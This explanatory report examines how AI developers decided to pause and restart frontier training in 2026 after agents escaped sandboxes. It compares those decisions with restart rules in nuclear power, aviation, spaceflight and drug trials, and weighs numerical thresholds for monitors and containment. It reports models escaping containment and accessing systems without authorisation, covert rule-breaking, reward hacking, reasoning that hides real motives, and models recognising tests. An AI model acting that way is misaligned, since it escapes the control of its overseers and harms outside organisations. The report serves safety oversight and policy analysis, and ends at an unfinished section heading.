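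As far as the public can see, the October restart was an ad hoc judgement, though it rested on much better evidence than the replay in the summer. The only criterion OpenAI had announced beforehand was its own confidence. It published its guidelines for safety cases on 28 September. It may have prepared safety cases for the runs that resumed on 1 October, but it does not appear to have released them.

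Press accounts of the restart do not say who approved it or report any outside check. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood said on 22 October that they had not verified OpenAI's repairs to the flaws they had found in the summer. OpenAI also appears to have restarted before finishing its wider review of what its agents had done since the Hugging Face incident. That review was apparently still going on in late October, and had by then led the company to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity.

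The 35-second halt that OpenAI made public in November addresses the failure of 20 September fairly directly. According to IT之家, the control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own shutdown. But the 35 seconds start when someone or something gives the order, and on 20 September more than two hours passed between the alert and the manual stop. A faster switch shortens that delay only if a person or an automatic rule gives the order sooner.

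### Internet access during training

OpenAI kept one restriction after the restart. It now trains its frontier models, and runs most of its evaluations, without live internet access, using an "offline world" of stored web pages and simulated applications. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) and many other reports in October presented this as a new policy. But in the statement that ETV Bharat quotes, OpenAI says that the model of 20 September had found a way out of this same offline world. The safeguards had therefore already failed in an offline setup, so the case for restarting had to rest on the repairs.

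OpenAI says it will keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but Diario TI points out that it has not said what improvements would be enough. The closest it has come to a condition is the prerequisite, reported by InfoCom, that it must be able to prevent a model's unauthorised access to the open internet at all times. Taken literally, this is a threshold of zero instances of unauthorised access. It is not easy to meet, because OpenAI needs some outside connections to run and monitor its experiments.

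OpenAI may be reluctant to specify more for practical reasons. An anonymous security engineer at the company, cited by InfoCom, wrote in September that thousands of researchers build, alter and test the training environments, which need access to many different tools and resources. A test score from October might be a poor guide to an environment that somebody changed in November. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that full separation was worth the burden for a company acting alone, since it would practically mean moving research teams into the data centres. These are good arguments for testing continuously and letting old results lapse, but less convincing ones for stating no condition at all.

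### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, in October. It shelved the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). On 18 November, OpenAI cited the model as one it was holding back because it needed "more time to meet our safety standards".

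This is the clearest example from 2026 of a company continuing to withhold a model because of a safety test. It also shows why a number would be useful. "Reliably" implies a rate, and OpenAI's testers presumably know how often the model strayed. If it strayed in one session in ten, the company may have months of work ahead, but if it was one in a million, other people might think the model already safe to release. Without knowing that rate and OpenAI's target, nobody outside the company can judge how far the model is from release. If it is released, outsiders will also struggle to tell whether the model has improved or the company has relaxed its standard.

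### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it disclosed on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This pause was narrower than OpenAI's in September. A model is most likely to attack real systems during evaluations of hacking ability and riskier training tasks, so a developer can remove much of the danger by stopping those while the rest of its training continues. Anthropic does not appear to have published a numerical condition for resuming either. In October it also began to limit its newer models' access to the open internet, two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy, according to InfoCom.

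In the most recent case, Anthropic decided to delay the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incidents, InfoCom reported on 1 December. It is debatable whether this counts as a safety pause. If it does, it is the only one of the year with a published number that determines when work may begin, and that number is a length of time. The delay might give Anthropic time to improve its safeguards, but as reported, its length doesn't depend on whether they improve.

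### Criteria that outsiders cannot see

The companies may still have had numerical standards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits it to setting efficacy thresholds for its safeguards, and someone probably consulted them before the company restarted training its most capable models. The evaluations it built from the long-horizon model's failures presumably produce scores. OpenAI also says it measures how easily monitors can detect unsafe behaviour in a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before deployment. Since October, it has used red-teaming results in the safety cases it relies on to decide whether training can proceed. Any of these could contain a precise limit on what OpenAI will accept.

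There may be good reasons to keep some of this private. Publishing a detection rate with details of the attempts that the monitor missed could help an attacker, and might even teach a future model what to avoid. That argument is strongest for the test details. An attacker seems to have less to gain from learning that OpenAI requires 99 per cent detection instead of 95, or that it will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of an escape during a run.

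Who made the decisions is also only partly public. In November, OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations at each stage and that a board committee may oversee them. This outlines the procedure but doesn't show who approved a particular restart or whether anyone objected. The company has since arranged for outside assessors to work inside it, and METR will examine its largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro. Those agreements came after the August and October restarts.

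Secrecy about the criteria also affects other developers. InfoCom reports that OpenAI said its autumn pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. OpenAI's competitors know that it stopped for 11 days and can halt a workload in 35 seconds. They likewise do not know what level of residual risk it considered acceptable on 1 October, because no company has published such a level for any of these restarts.

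| What stopped | For how long | Published grounds for restarting | Numbers published | Who decided | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a long-horizon model | Dates not given; limited access back several weeks before 20 July | Replay of "a small set" of past failures; misses judged low-severity | None on the safeguards' performance | OpenAI; no names given | None reported |
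| OpenAI: research runs with code execution or internet tools, after the July breach | Varied; many workloads still paused on 18 August | Case-by-case review against new security requirements | None | OpenAI; no names given | None reported |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Hardened environments, red-teaming, wider monitoring | 30 minutes to alert; 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm; about 20% more computing | OpenAI; no names given | None reported; METR and Redwood assessed the earlier monitoring |
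| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August; no end date given | Evidence sought from smaller runs and evaluations | No required score | OpenAI; no names given | None reported |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | Repairs; no hidden route that agents could "trivially exploit" | Alert in under 15 minutes; manual stop about 2.5 hours later; 35-second halt, reported in November | OpenAI; no names given | None reported |
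| OpenAI: live internet access in frontier training | Still in force in November | Not restarted; "better safeguards" unspecified | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still on hold on 18 November | Not released; must meet OpenAI's "safety standards" | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | No restart test reported | None reported | No names reported | None reported |
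| Anthropic: pre-training of new advanced models | Six weeks | The delay runs out | Six weeks | Anthropic; no names reported | None reported |

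## How do nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous fields decide to restart?

Nuclear and aviation regulators have numerical safety goals, but in the restarts described here they did not treat reaching a number as enough. They use the numbers mainly to design machines and to judge whether their own rules are strict enough. After a failure idles a reactor or an aircraft fleet, officials work through a written list of repairs and tests, then decide whether to restart it. Officials in spaceflight, virus research and drug testing have ended stoppages in much the same way, with fewer numbers.

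### Nuclear safety goals

American law requires nuclear plants to give the public "adequate protection". Congress left the phrase undefined, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, has to decide what it means. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from 2025, nobody had a method for estimating the overall risk of an ordinary American reactor until 1975. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety pressed for numerical goals. The committee accepted that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision, and wanted the numbers as yardsticks for that judgement.

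The NRC's 1986 goals include two risk thresholds, both set relative to the risks people already face. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes. An American's risk of dying in an accident is very roughly 1 in 2,000 a year, so the first goal works out at about 1 in 2 million a year.

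Inspectors cannot observe a risk of 1 in 2 million, so the NRC looked for measures more directly tied to the plant's equipment. In 1990 it endorsed a benchmark for core damage of less than 1 chance in 10,000 per reactor per year. For new designs, it also accepted an objective that containment, the structure meant to keep radioactive material in after an accident, should fail in no more than one in ten cases of core damage.

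The NRC's 1986 policy also proposed a limit of 1 in a million per year on a "large release" of radioactive material. NRC staff spent several years trying to define "large" and gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals. An AI developer that wanted to cap the frequency of "serious" escapes would first have to solve a similar problem in defining "serious".

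To estimate the chance of core damage, analysts list the events that could begin an accident, work out how often each is likely to happen, and multiply that frequency by the chance that the safety systems then fail. They can do this because they have decades of failure records for pumps and valves in similar reactors, the physics of a reactor is well understood, and a plant changes little from year to year.

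Even with these advantages, the commissioners decided in 1990 that the estimates were too uncertain to use as "licensing standards or requirements". They kept the goals for judging the regulations as a whole and left adequate protection to be decided plant by plant. They also agreed that how well people run a plant is vital to its safety but cannot be quantified in the same way.

AI developers could collect some of the failure data that reactor analysts have, because sandboxes, alarms and shutdown controls are ordinary engineering and a company could record how often each one fails. But a model, unlike a pump, may well search for the weakest control, so a failure rate recorded with last month's model may not apply to this month's. AI developers also have no equivalent of reactor physics for calculating, from a training plan, how often the resulting model will try to escape.

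### The estimate that kept Davis-Besse running

The NRC used a risk estimate at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but relied little on one afterwards. In 2001, engineers at another plant found cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year or justify waiting. Inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled at the end of March 2002. NRC staff prepared a shutdown order, then dropped it when the company offered to shut the reactor down by 16 February.

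GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the US Congress's audit office, reconstructs the arithmetic behind this decision. The NRC estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a tube would break away and let coolant escape. It used the operator's estimate of about 1 in 370 for the chance that such a leak would damage the core. Multiplying the two gives an added risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year.

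That was more than five times the 1 in 100,000 level at which NRC guidance would generally rule out a change to a plant's licence, but the reactor kept running. NRC officials defended the figure by saying that the plant would run for only seven more weeks and that the agency had at times allowed much higher risks elsewhere. The NRC had no guidance written for shutdown decisions, and its staff disagreed about what the estimate was for. One official told GAO that he had ignored it, while others had largely relied on it.

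GAO's consultants also thought the estimate was too low, mainly because it left out corrosion. When the plant finally shut down, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity through the six-inch steel lid. The coolant was still held in only by a thin lining that was never designed to hold the pressure and had begun to bulge.

In a later preliminary analysis, the NRC put the chance of core damage in the year before the discovery at 6 in 1,000, about 110 times the 2001 estimate. The later figure includes design faults in pumps and in a water-recirculation system, so the two don't cover quite the same risks. But the reactor had those faults when the NRC was deciding about it, and the 2001 calculation could include only foreseen failures. The NRC objected that GAO's draft lacked a balanced perspective (NRC 2004), and it rejected the recommendation to write guidance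 for shutdown decisions.

### The checklist that restarted it

A week after the discovery, the NRC sent FirstEnergy a letter listing six commitments to complete, rather than asking for a better risk estimate and letting the reactor restart once the figure fell below a limit. The commitments included finding the root cause, checking the rest of the cooling system for similar damage, and meeting the NRC to obtain its approval for a restart.

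In April 2002 the NRC created an oversight panel, whose eight members included the senior inspector stationed at the plant and a risk analyst, according to the panel's charter from the NRC. The panel issued a restart checklist in August. NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004) reproduces the final version, which has 31 items under seven headings:

- the root causes of the damage
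- safety equipment
- safety programmes, such as the one for managing corrosion
- the organisation and the performance of its staff
- readiness of the plant and its operators
- licensing questions
- the commitments in the March letter

Some items on the list depended on measurements, but none was a core-damage frequency. Engineers tested the containment for leaks, timed the control rods as they dropped into the core, and checked the new lid at full operating pressure and temperature. Each test covered one part of the plant, and passing it closed at most one item.

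Other items needed judgement throughout. Inspectors found that the programme through which the plant's staff report and fix problems still had deficiencies, but they accepted it as good enough for a restart, and the company promised further improvements. The panel also never got a definitive account of how the cavity had formed. NRC staff called the company's explanation "a plausible scenario" and considered this sufficient because the company was replacing the lid with an unused one from a cancelled plant in Michigan.

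OpenAI likewise abandoned the model that escaped in September 2026. But inspectors could check the replacement lid against an engineering code for pressure vessels, while AI developers have no such code for a replacement model.

The panel revised the checklist three times as inspections went on, so FirstEnergy could not know in 2002 everything it would have to show in 2004. But a list frozen in August 2002 would have left out anything important that inspectors found later. The panel wrote the criteria before the decision but after the incident, which is a weaker form of structured judgement than having criteria in place from the start.

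As the work neared completion, the panel asked NRC staff whether they had any remaining doubts about the plant, its chairman reported in *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (Grobe, 2004). The panel added each doubt to a list of matters to resolve before restart, and each resolution had to be documented. The final version of that list, NRC's *Restart Action Matrix* (2004), is 47 pages long. The company also had its own review panel, which included outside industry experts, according to FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, FENOC (2003).

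The oversight panel recommended a restart on 26 February 2004. James Caldwell, the NRC's regional administrator, approved it on 8 March, just over two years after the shutdown. He wrote that the agency had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run safely.

On its own, "reasonable assurance" is no more precise than OpenAI's "confident". But an outsider can still find out what Caldwell relied on, because the NRC released inspection reports for the checklist items and held frequent public meetings. Caldwell, who signed the approval, also worked for the regulator rather than the company selling the plant's electricity.

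The approval came with conditions. NRC inspectors watched the restart around the clock, and the panel stayed in place afterwards. The company had to pay for independent assessments of its operations, engineering, problem-fixing and safety culture every year for five years. It also had to stop and inspect key parts of the cooling system halfway through the next fuel cycle. An AI developer could do much the same by restarting a run with outside assessors present and a set date for stopping to check it again. GAO did not examine the restart decision, so the evidence that it was sound comes largely from the NRC, which made the decision.

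### One in a billion per flight hour

Civil aviation has the best-known numerical safety standard. A catastrophic failure, one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people aboard, must be "extremely improbable". In guidance, this means an average probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the figure comes from. The safety objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, each one may use up a hundredth of that allowance:

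1 in 10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per hour.

The figure of 100 is an assumption, so even this famous threshold contains a round number that somebody had to choose.

Aircraft designers must also meet requirements that do not depend on probability. Under European guidance, which the training company Sassofia (2024) summarises, designers should assume that any single part may fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) requires that no such failure prevent a safe landing. A design therefore fails the rules if losing one part would bring down the aircraft, however reliable that part is. According to the circular, designers also usually need two or more protective techniques. The European guidance describes its probability ranges as "aids to engineering judgment" (quoted in another summary, Sassofia, 2024).

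Engineers calculate whether a new aircraft meets the limit from the failure rates of its components, which they know from long service in many aircraft, rather than by flying it for a billion hours. The calculation remains valid because a certified design stays largely the same for years, and a manufacturer needs approval to make significant changes. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one step in the argument that they are safe. They criticise many AI safety cases for relying too heavily on tests that found nothing wrong with a finished model.

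One advantage of AI is that data on common failures accumulate quickly, because every copy of a released model is identical and a popular model may handle more requests in a day than an airliner makes flights in its lifetime. But the data lose much of their value when the next model arrives, and they are of limited use for a model in training, which changes with every update and which no customer has used.

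### The return of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a model certified under these rules, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, a false sensor reading led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had expected pilots to recognise and correct this fault quickly. Boeing had therefore classed it as less severe than catastrophic, so the limit of one in a billion did not apply. The limit protected passengers only from failures that had been classed correctly.

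The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 Max on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order on 18 November 2020. The review took 20 months, according to *After nearly 2 years, FAA clears Boeing 737 Max to fly again* (Krisher and Koenig, 2020). *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, a document on the US Senate commerce committee's website, lists six design issues and one maintenance issue that the FAA identified for correction. Boeing rewrote the flight-control software to compare two sensors instead of relying on one, and to stop it from overpowering the pilots by activating repeatedly. The FAA concluded that this and the other changes to the design, crew procedures and maintenance "effectively mitigate" the issues.

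Lifting the order did not immediately return any aircraft to service. AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020) reports that the FAA still had to approve revised pilot training for each American airline that flew the MAX. Airlines also had to complete the modifications the FAA had ordered. For newly built aircraft held back by the grounding, the agency carried out "in-person, individual reviews" (FAA, 2020). FAA instructions to inspectors also covered each airline's maintenance manuals and its list of equipment that may be out of order when an aircraft departs.

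The redesigned system had to satisfy the ordinary certification rules, including the one on failure probabilities. Meeting a numerical standard was therefore necessary for this restart but far from sufficient, because it could not have shown that an airline had trained its pilots or that a particular aircraft was fit to fly after more than a year in storage.

OpenAI's restarts in August 2026 also happened piece by piece, but the FAA's restart was easier to follow. The agency had published what every aircraft and airline had to do, so a passenger could in principle check whether an airline had done it.

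### The Space Shuttle after Columbia

The Shuttle programme came closer than either of these to scoring a restart. Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, after foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. The accident investigation board made 29 recommendations and said NASA should complete 15 of them before the next flight. NASA then appointed an outside task group, led by the former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, to judge whether it had met the intent of each of those 15.

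The group found that NASA had met 12 of the 15. The three it had not fully met were the most closely connected with the accident: stopping the tank from shedding debris, strengthening the orbiter against impacts, and developing the ability to inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit. The group had no power to prevent a launch. NASA argued that it had reduced the risk enough, and Discovery flew on 26 July 2005.

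During the launch, a large piece of foam came off the tank. It missed the orbiter, and the crew landed safely, but NASA did not launch another Shuttle for almost a year. A rule that required NASA to meet 80 per cent of the recommendations would have permitted the July launch, because it had met 12 of the 15. Such a rule would have given the debris problem the same weight as a recommendation to take better photographs of the launch. A developer that counts closed items on a restart list could make the same mistake, for example by reporting that it had repaired nine out of ten flaws when the tenth was the one that would let the AI system escape.

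Before the next flight, in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching because of the remaining foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that if the Shuttle were damaged, NASA would probably lose the vehicle but not the crew, who could shelter on the space station. The flight went well, though that does not prove he was right. The disagreement and the name of the person who had accepted the risk were both on record.

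NASA had estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle, but before the Challenger disaster of 1986 its managers' and engineers' estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. Shuttles flew only 113 missions up to and including Columbia's last, and two ended in disaster. The physics was well understood, but engineers kept modifying the vehicle, and many of its dangers came from how parts interacted during a launch. The largest AI training runs resemble Shuttle flights more than airline flights, because there are few of them and no two are the same.

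### Virus research and drug trials

In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. It asked for an assessment of the risks and benefits before deciding what to do next. The consultants, Gryphon Scientific, produced a long quantitative study, but they mostly compared the danger of modified viruses with that of natural ones because they lacked good data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes and infections escape.

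The pause had begun with a serious attempt to measure that risk, but the government ended it in December 2017 without adopting a numerical limit. Instead, it introduced a framework of eight criteria that a proposed experiment must meet before it can receive funding. For instance, there must be no safer method that is equally effective, the institution must have shown that it can do the work securely, and the potential benefits must justify the risks. Experts from several disciplines judge whether the proposal meets the criteria, and the funding agency makes the final decision.

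AI developers have one advantage over virologists because they can stage thousands of escape attempts in a sealed environment and count the results, while nobody can ethically release a virus to find out how well it spreads. But neither field can directly measure the probability of a catastrophe.

Drug regulation has a routine procedure for restarting clinical trials. If the US Food and Drug Administration thinks a trial exposes people to an unreasonable risk, or lacks the information to judge, it can impose a clinical hold, which delays or suspends the trial. It must explain its reasons in writing. Once the agency receives a response from the company that addresses every point, it has 30 days to reply. The trial may resume only after the agency tells the company it can.

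The rule for starting a new trial is more lenient. A company may generally begin 30 days after submitting its application if the agency has not objected, but the agency's silence never permits a restart after a hold. The law thus shifts the burden of proof after a failure. The 30 days also protect the company, which knows when it will get an answer and which points it has to address. No developer in the AI pauses of 2026 had to satisfy anyone outside the company through a known procedure.

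Numbers play a larger part within a drug trial. Researchers often fix in advance how many serious side effects will stop it, and after a hold they may have to lower the dose. These limits work because every patient receives the same compound in a known dose, and doctors can count how many become ill. A developer can likewise freeze a model and test that exact version repeatedly. But when a training run resumes, the model changes again, unlike the compound in a drug trial.

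### The British bands of tolerable risk

British safety regulators give numbers a fixed role in their decisions but don't decide every case by numbers alone. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, developed this approach for nuclear power in the late 1980s and set out a general version in 2001 in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The approach divides risks into three bands, using two thresholds for a person's chance of being killed in a year.

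| Band | Risk to a worker | Risk to a member of the public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | From 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in a million | From 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in a million | Keep reducing the risk until a further step would cost grossly more than it is worth |
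| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Maintain the existing precautions |

Most arguments take place in the middle band. An operator there has to name the further safeguards it could add and show that the cost of each would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed, even though its risk is already under the upper line. The word "grossly" puts the burden on the operator, because a safeguard that costs slightly more than its benefit is still required. The lines are guidelines for inspectors, and deciding what is disproportionate takes judgement.

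The NRC's advisory committee proposed something similar for American reactors in 1980. For each danger, it wanted a limit that no plant could exceed and a lower figure as the goal, according to the NRC history. Plants that met the limits would still have had to consider improvements costing up to $1 million for each delayed cancer death avoided and $5 million for each early death avoided. The 1986 policy kept goals but had no such limits.

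The British document also suggests that the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site should not exceed 1 in 5,000 per year. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses almost the same number of deaths to define a systemic risk but attaches no probability to it. The British figure shows that a regulator can publish such a probability, but it was made for industrial plants and may not be strict enough for a technology whose accidents might spread beyond one site.

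Under this approach, a paused training run would stay stopped if its estimated risk was above the upper line, regardless of a rival's release date. Below that line, the developer would have to explain why it had not added another layer of containment or a faster shutdown before restarting. Because the two lines for the public are a factor of 100 apart, a rough estimate may be enough to place a risk in the right band, so the method tolerates more error than a single threshold would. But the 2001 estimate for Davis-Besse may have been too low by about that factor, even though analysts had decades of reactor data.

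## What would a numerical threshold have to measure?

The British bands are only useful if somebody can say roughly how large a risk is. For paused AI work, the number would have to measure the serious harm expected while the developer has permission to continue. Nobody can observe this directly, so a developer can either estimate it by multiplying estimates for each step that leads to harm, or set a threshold for one step, such as the monitor's detection rate, and rely on assumptions about the others. Estimates of the total harm can currently differ by a factor of ten or more, and the figure for a single step can look excellent even when the overall risk is high.

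### From episodes to harm

Reinforcement learning consists of episodes, in each of which the model attempts one task. An episode ends in serious harm if the model tries something unsafe, containment fails, and nobody stops the breach in time. The expected harm from a run is therefore:

number of episodes × chance of an unsafe attempt per episode × chance that containment fails, given an attempt × chance that nobody stops the breach in time, given that containment has failed × average severity of an uncontrolled breach

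Take an invented run of a million episodes. The model makes an unsafe attempt in 1 episode per 1,000, or 1,000 attempts in all. Containment fails in 1 attempt per 100, which gives ten breaches. Staff and automatic controls stop nine of the ten in time, which leaves one:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1

The developer should expect one uncontrolled breach on average, although none of the three rates sounds alarming. If breaches occur independently, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent. How much this matters depends on how severe the breach is. The model might post a benchmark answer on a public website, or it might break into a hospital's network.

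Each safeguard acts on a different link in the chain. The table shows what happens if the developer improves one link tenfold and leaves the others unchanged.

| Change | Link it acts on | New value | Expected uncontrolled breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for only a tenth of the run | Number of episodes | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Better alignment training | Unsafe attempts | 1 in 10,000 episodes | 0.1 |
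| A further layer of network isolation | Containment failure | 1 in 1,000 attempts | 0.1 |
| Faster automatic shutdown | Late stopping | 1 in 100 breaches | 0.1 |
| No passwords or customer data within reach | Severity | A tenth of the harm per breach | 1, but a tenth as harmful |

All five changes reduce the expected harm by the same amount, so a developer judging by expected harm alone would choose the easiest, probably the shorter permission, which requires no engineering. But the risk returns with the next 100,000 episodes, so the developer gains little unless somebody examines the results before extending the permission.

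A developer can stop too late because its monitor misses a breach or because the shutdown is too slow. Suppose the monitor detects 99 per cent of breaches, and the shutdown works in time for 91 per cent of those detected. About 10 per cent of breaches then go uncontrolled. Raising detection to 99.9 per cent reduces this only to about 9 per cent, while raising the shutdown's success rate to 99 per cent reduces it to about 2 per cent. If this developer set its threshold on detection, it would be improving the part that makes less difference.

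### When links fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one accounts for the failures that came before it. The last probability must be the chance of stopping a breach late, given that the model has just defeated containment, which may be quite different from the chance in an ordinary drill.

In the invented run, suppose the developer measured the 1-in-10 rate by staging attempts of every kind, most of them clumsy. The ten attempts that defeat containment are likely to be among the cleverest and hardest to notice. If staff stop only half of them in time, the developer should expect five uncontrolled breaches. If the flaw that opened the sandbox also disabled the alarm, it should expect ten. The separate test results would be the same in all three cases.

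Failures can also cluster within a run. Suppose someone misconfigures the sandbox in one run out of 100, so that every attempt in that run succeeds, while containment never fails in the other 99. Averaged over all the runs, containment still fails in 1 attempt per 100, and the expected number of uncontrolled breaches is still one per run, but 99 runs have none and the other has about 100. The chance that any given run has an uncontrolled breach falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent, while the worst case becomes far more serious, especially if the escaped agents can work together. A limit on the average does not distinguish clustered failures from ones spread across runs. Such clustering is realistic, since the September escape came through a configuration error.

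Risk analysts know about this problem but often leave it out of their models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent and that this assumption is "rarely justified". An AI system that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at avoiding detection. Correcting for such connections takes a lot of work, because a calculation with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45.

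### Six candidate measures

The full chain is hard to estimate, so a developer might prefer to base its threshold on something it can count in its own logs or tests. Of the six measures that come up most often, four describe links in the chain. The other two, readability of reasoning and evaluation awareness, affect how much anyone can trust those four.

The rate of misaligned action is the share of episodes in which the model does something its developers would forbid. It directly affects how many attempts containment has to withstand. In tests that OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research published in September 2025, additional training reduced covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in OpenAI's o3 model. Even at 0.4 per cent, a run of a million episodes would include 4,000 such actions, four times as many as in the invented run. The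 comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers designed their tests to provoke misbehaviour, and most training tasks are less tempting. A rate therefore means little unless the developer also describes the tasks. It also counts a trivial shortcut the same as an attack on another company unless someone grades the severity of each action, which requires judgement.

A threshold should fix a monitor's false-alarm rate as well as its detection rate, because a monitor that flags every episode detects 100 per cent of attempts. Suppose the monitor in the invented run catches 99 per cent of the 1,000 attempts and flags 1 per cent of the harmless episodes. It raises 990 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about ten in every eleven alarms are false. Staff would need about 5,500 hours to check all the alarms at half an hour each. They would soon start dismissing alarms without checking them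 properly, and the real detection rate would fall.

OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that a monitor caught 95 per cent of reward hacks in coding tasks when it could read the model's reasoning, and 60 per cent when it saw only the model's actions. OpenAI published neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for the monitoring system it introduced in August 2026. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend live monitoring with "high recall" (a high detection rate), but the newspaper reports no figure.

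The time from alert to stop is easier to measure. OpenAI has published two stopping times, 35 seconds after an order and about two and a half hours in September. The longer one is better evidence of what happens in a real emergency, but neither includes the time before the alarm. OpenAI also aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, but it counts those minutes only from when its monitoring surfaces the activity, so an alert could be on time even if the model had gone unnoticed for a day. A better measure would run from the first unauthorised action to the complete stop. The limit should apply to nearly all incidents rather than the average one, and it should be shorter than the time the model needs to do serious damage. An attacker can copy a password in seconds, so no realistic stopping time is short enough for some harms, and containment has to prevent them instead.

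Containment could be rated by the effort needed to breach it, much as testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they withstand an expert with tools. For a sandbox, the unit might be hours of work by a skilled person or an AI agent. OpenAI's October finding about "trivially" exploitable routes is in effect such a rating, though it gives no hours. An effort rating is more informative than a count of known holes, since a sandbox may have none only because nobody has looked hard. But unlike a safe-cracker, who has to start again with every safe, a model in training may learn from each attempt. Even a sandbox that takes a red team 1,000 agent-hours to break may not be secure, because the 1,000 attempts in the invented run, at an hour each, add up to the same effort. An effort rating also doesn't account for a configuration error that lets the model out without any effort.

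The rating also depends on who attacks the sandbox. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines suggest red-teaming the sandbox and its supporting systems with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during the training run. The attacker would then have roughly the same abilities as the model the sandbox has to contain, at least when the test is run.

The readability of a model's reasoning matters because many monitors rely on the text the model produces while working through a problem. If that text is accurate and clear, a monitor can spot a plan before the model acts on it. But the text may omit the model's real reasons. When Anthropic added hints to test questions in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of the cases in which the model had used one. Training that penalises a model for stating bad plans can make this worse, because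 the model learns to leave them out. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders not see the reasoning. A readability score cannot be inserted into the chain as another factor. It works better as a condition, so that a developer may rely on its measured detection rate only while readability stays above some level.

Evaluation awareness makes every figure from a test less reliable. If the model recognises half of its tests and always behaves well in those, the true rate of misbehaviour is twice the measured one. If it recognises 90 per cent, the true rate is ten times the measured one, and the invented run would have ten expected uncontrolled breaches instead of one. In 2025, researchers from Apollo Research and MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini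 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better.

OpenAI's guidelines say that developers should track whether models recognise tests and should set "blocking thresholds", according to The Indian Express. This is a clear proposal for a number that could keep a run paused, although the newspaper gives no value. The number would be hard to interpret, because developers mostly learn that a model has recognised a test when its output mentions it. A falling score could mean that the tests have become more realistic, or that the model still recognises them but has stopped mentioning it.

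The four research results from 2025 concern models that developers have since replaced, and the researchers did not propose any of these results as a condition for restarting development. They do show that laboratories can quantify these measures.

### Choosing the limit

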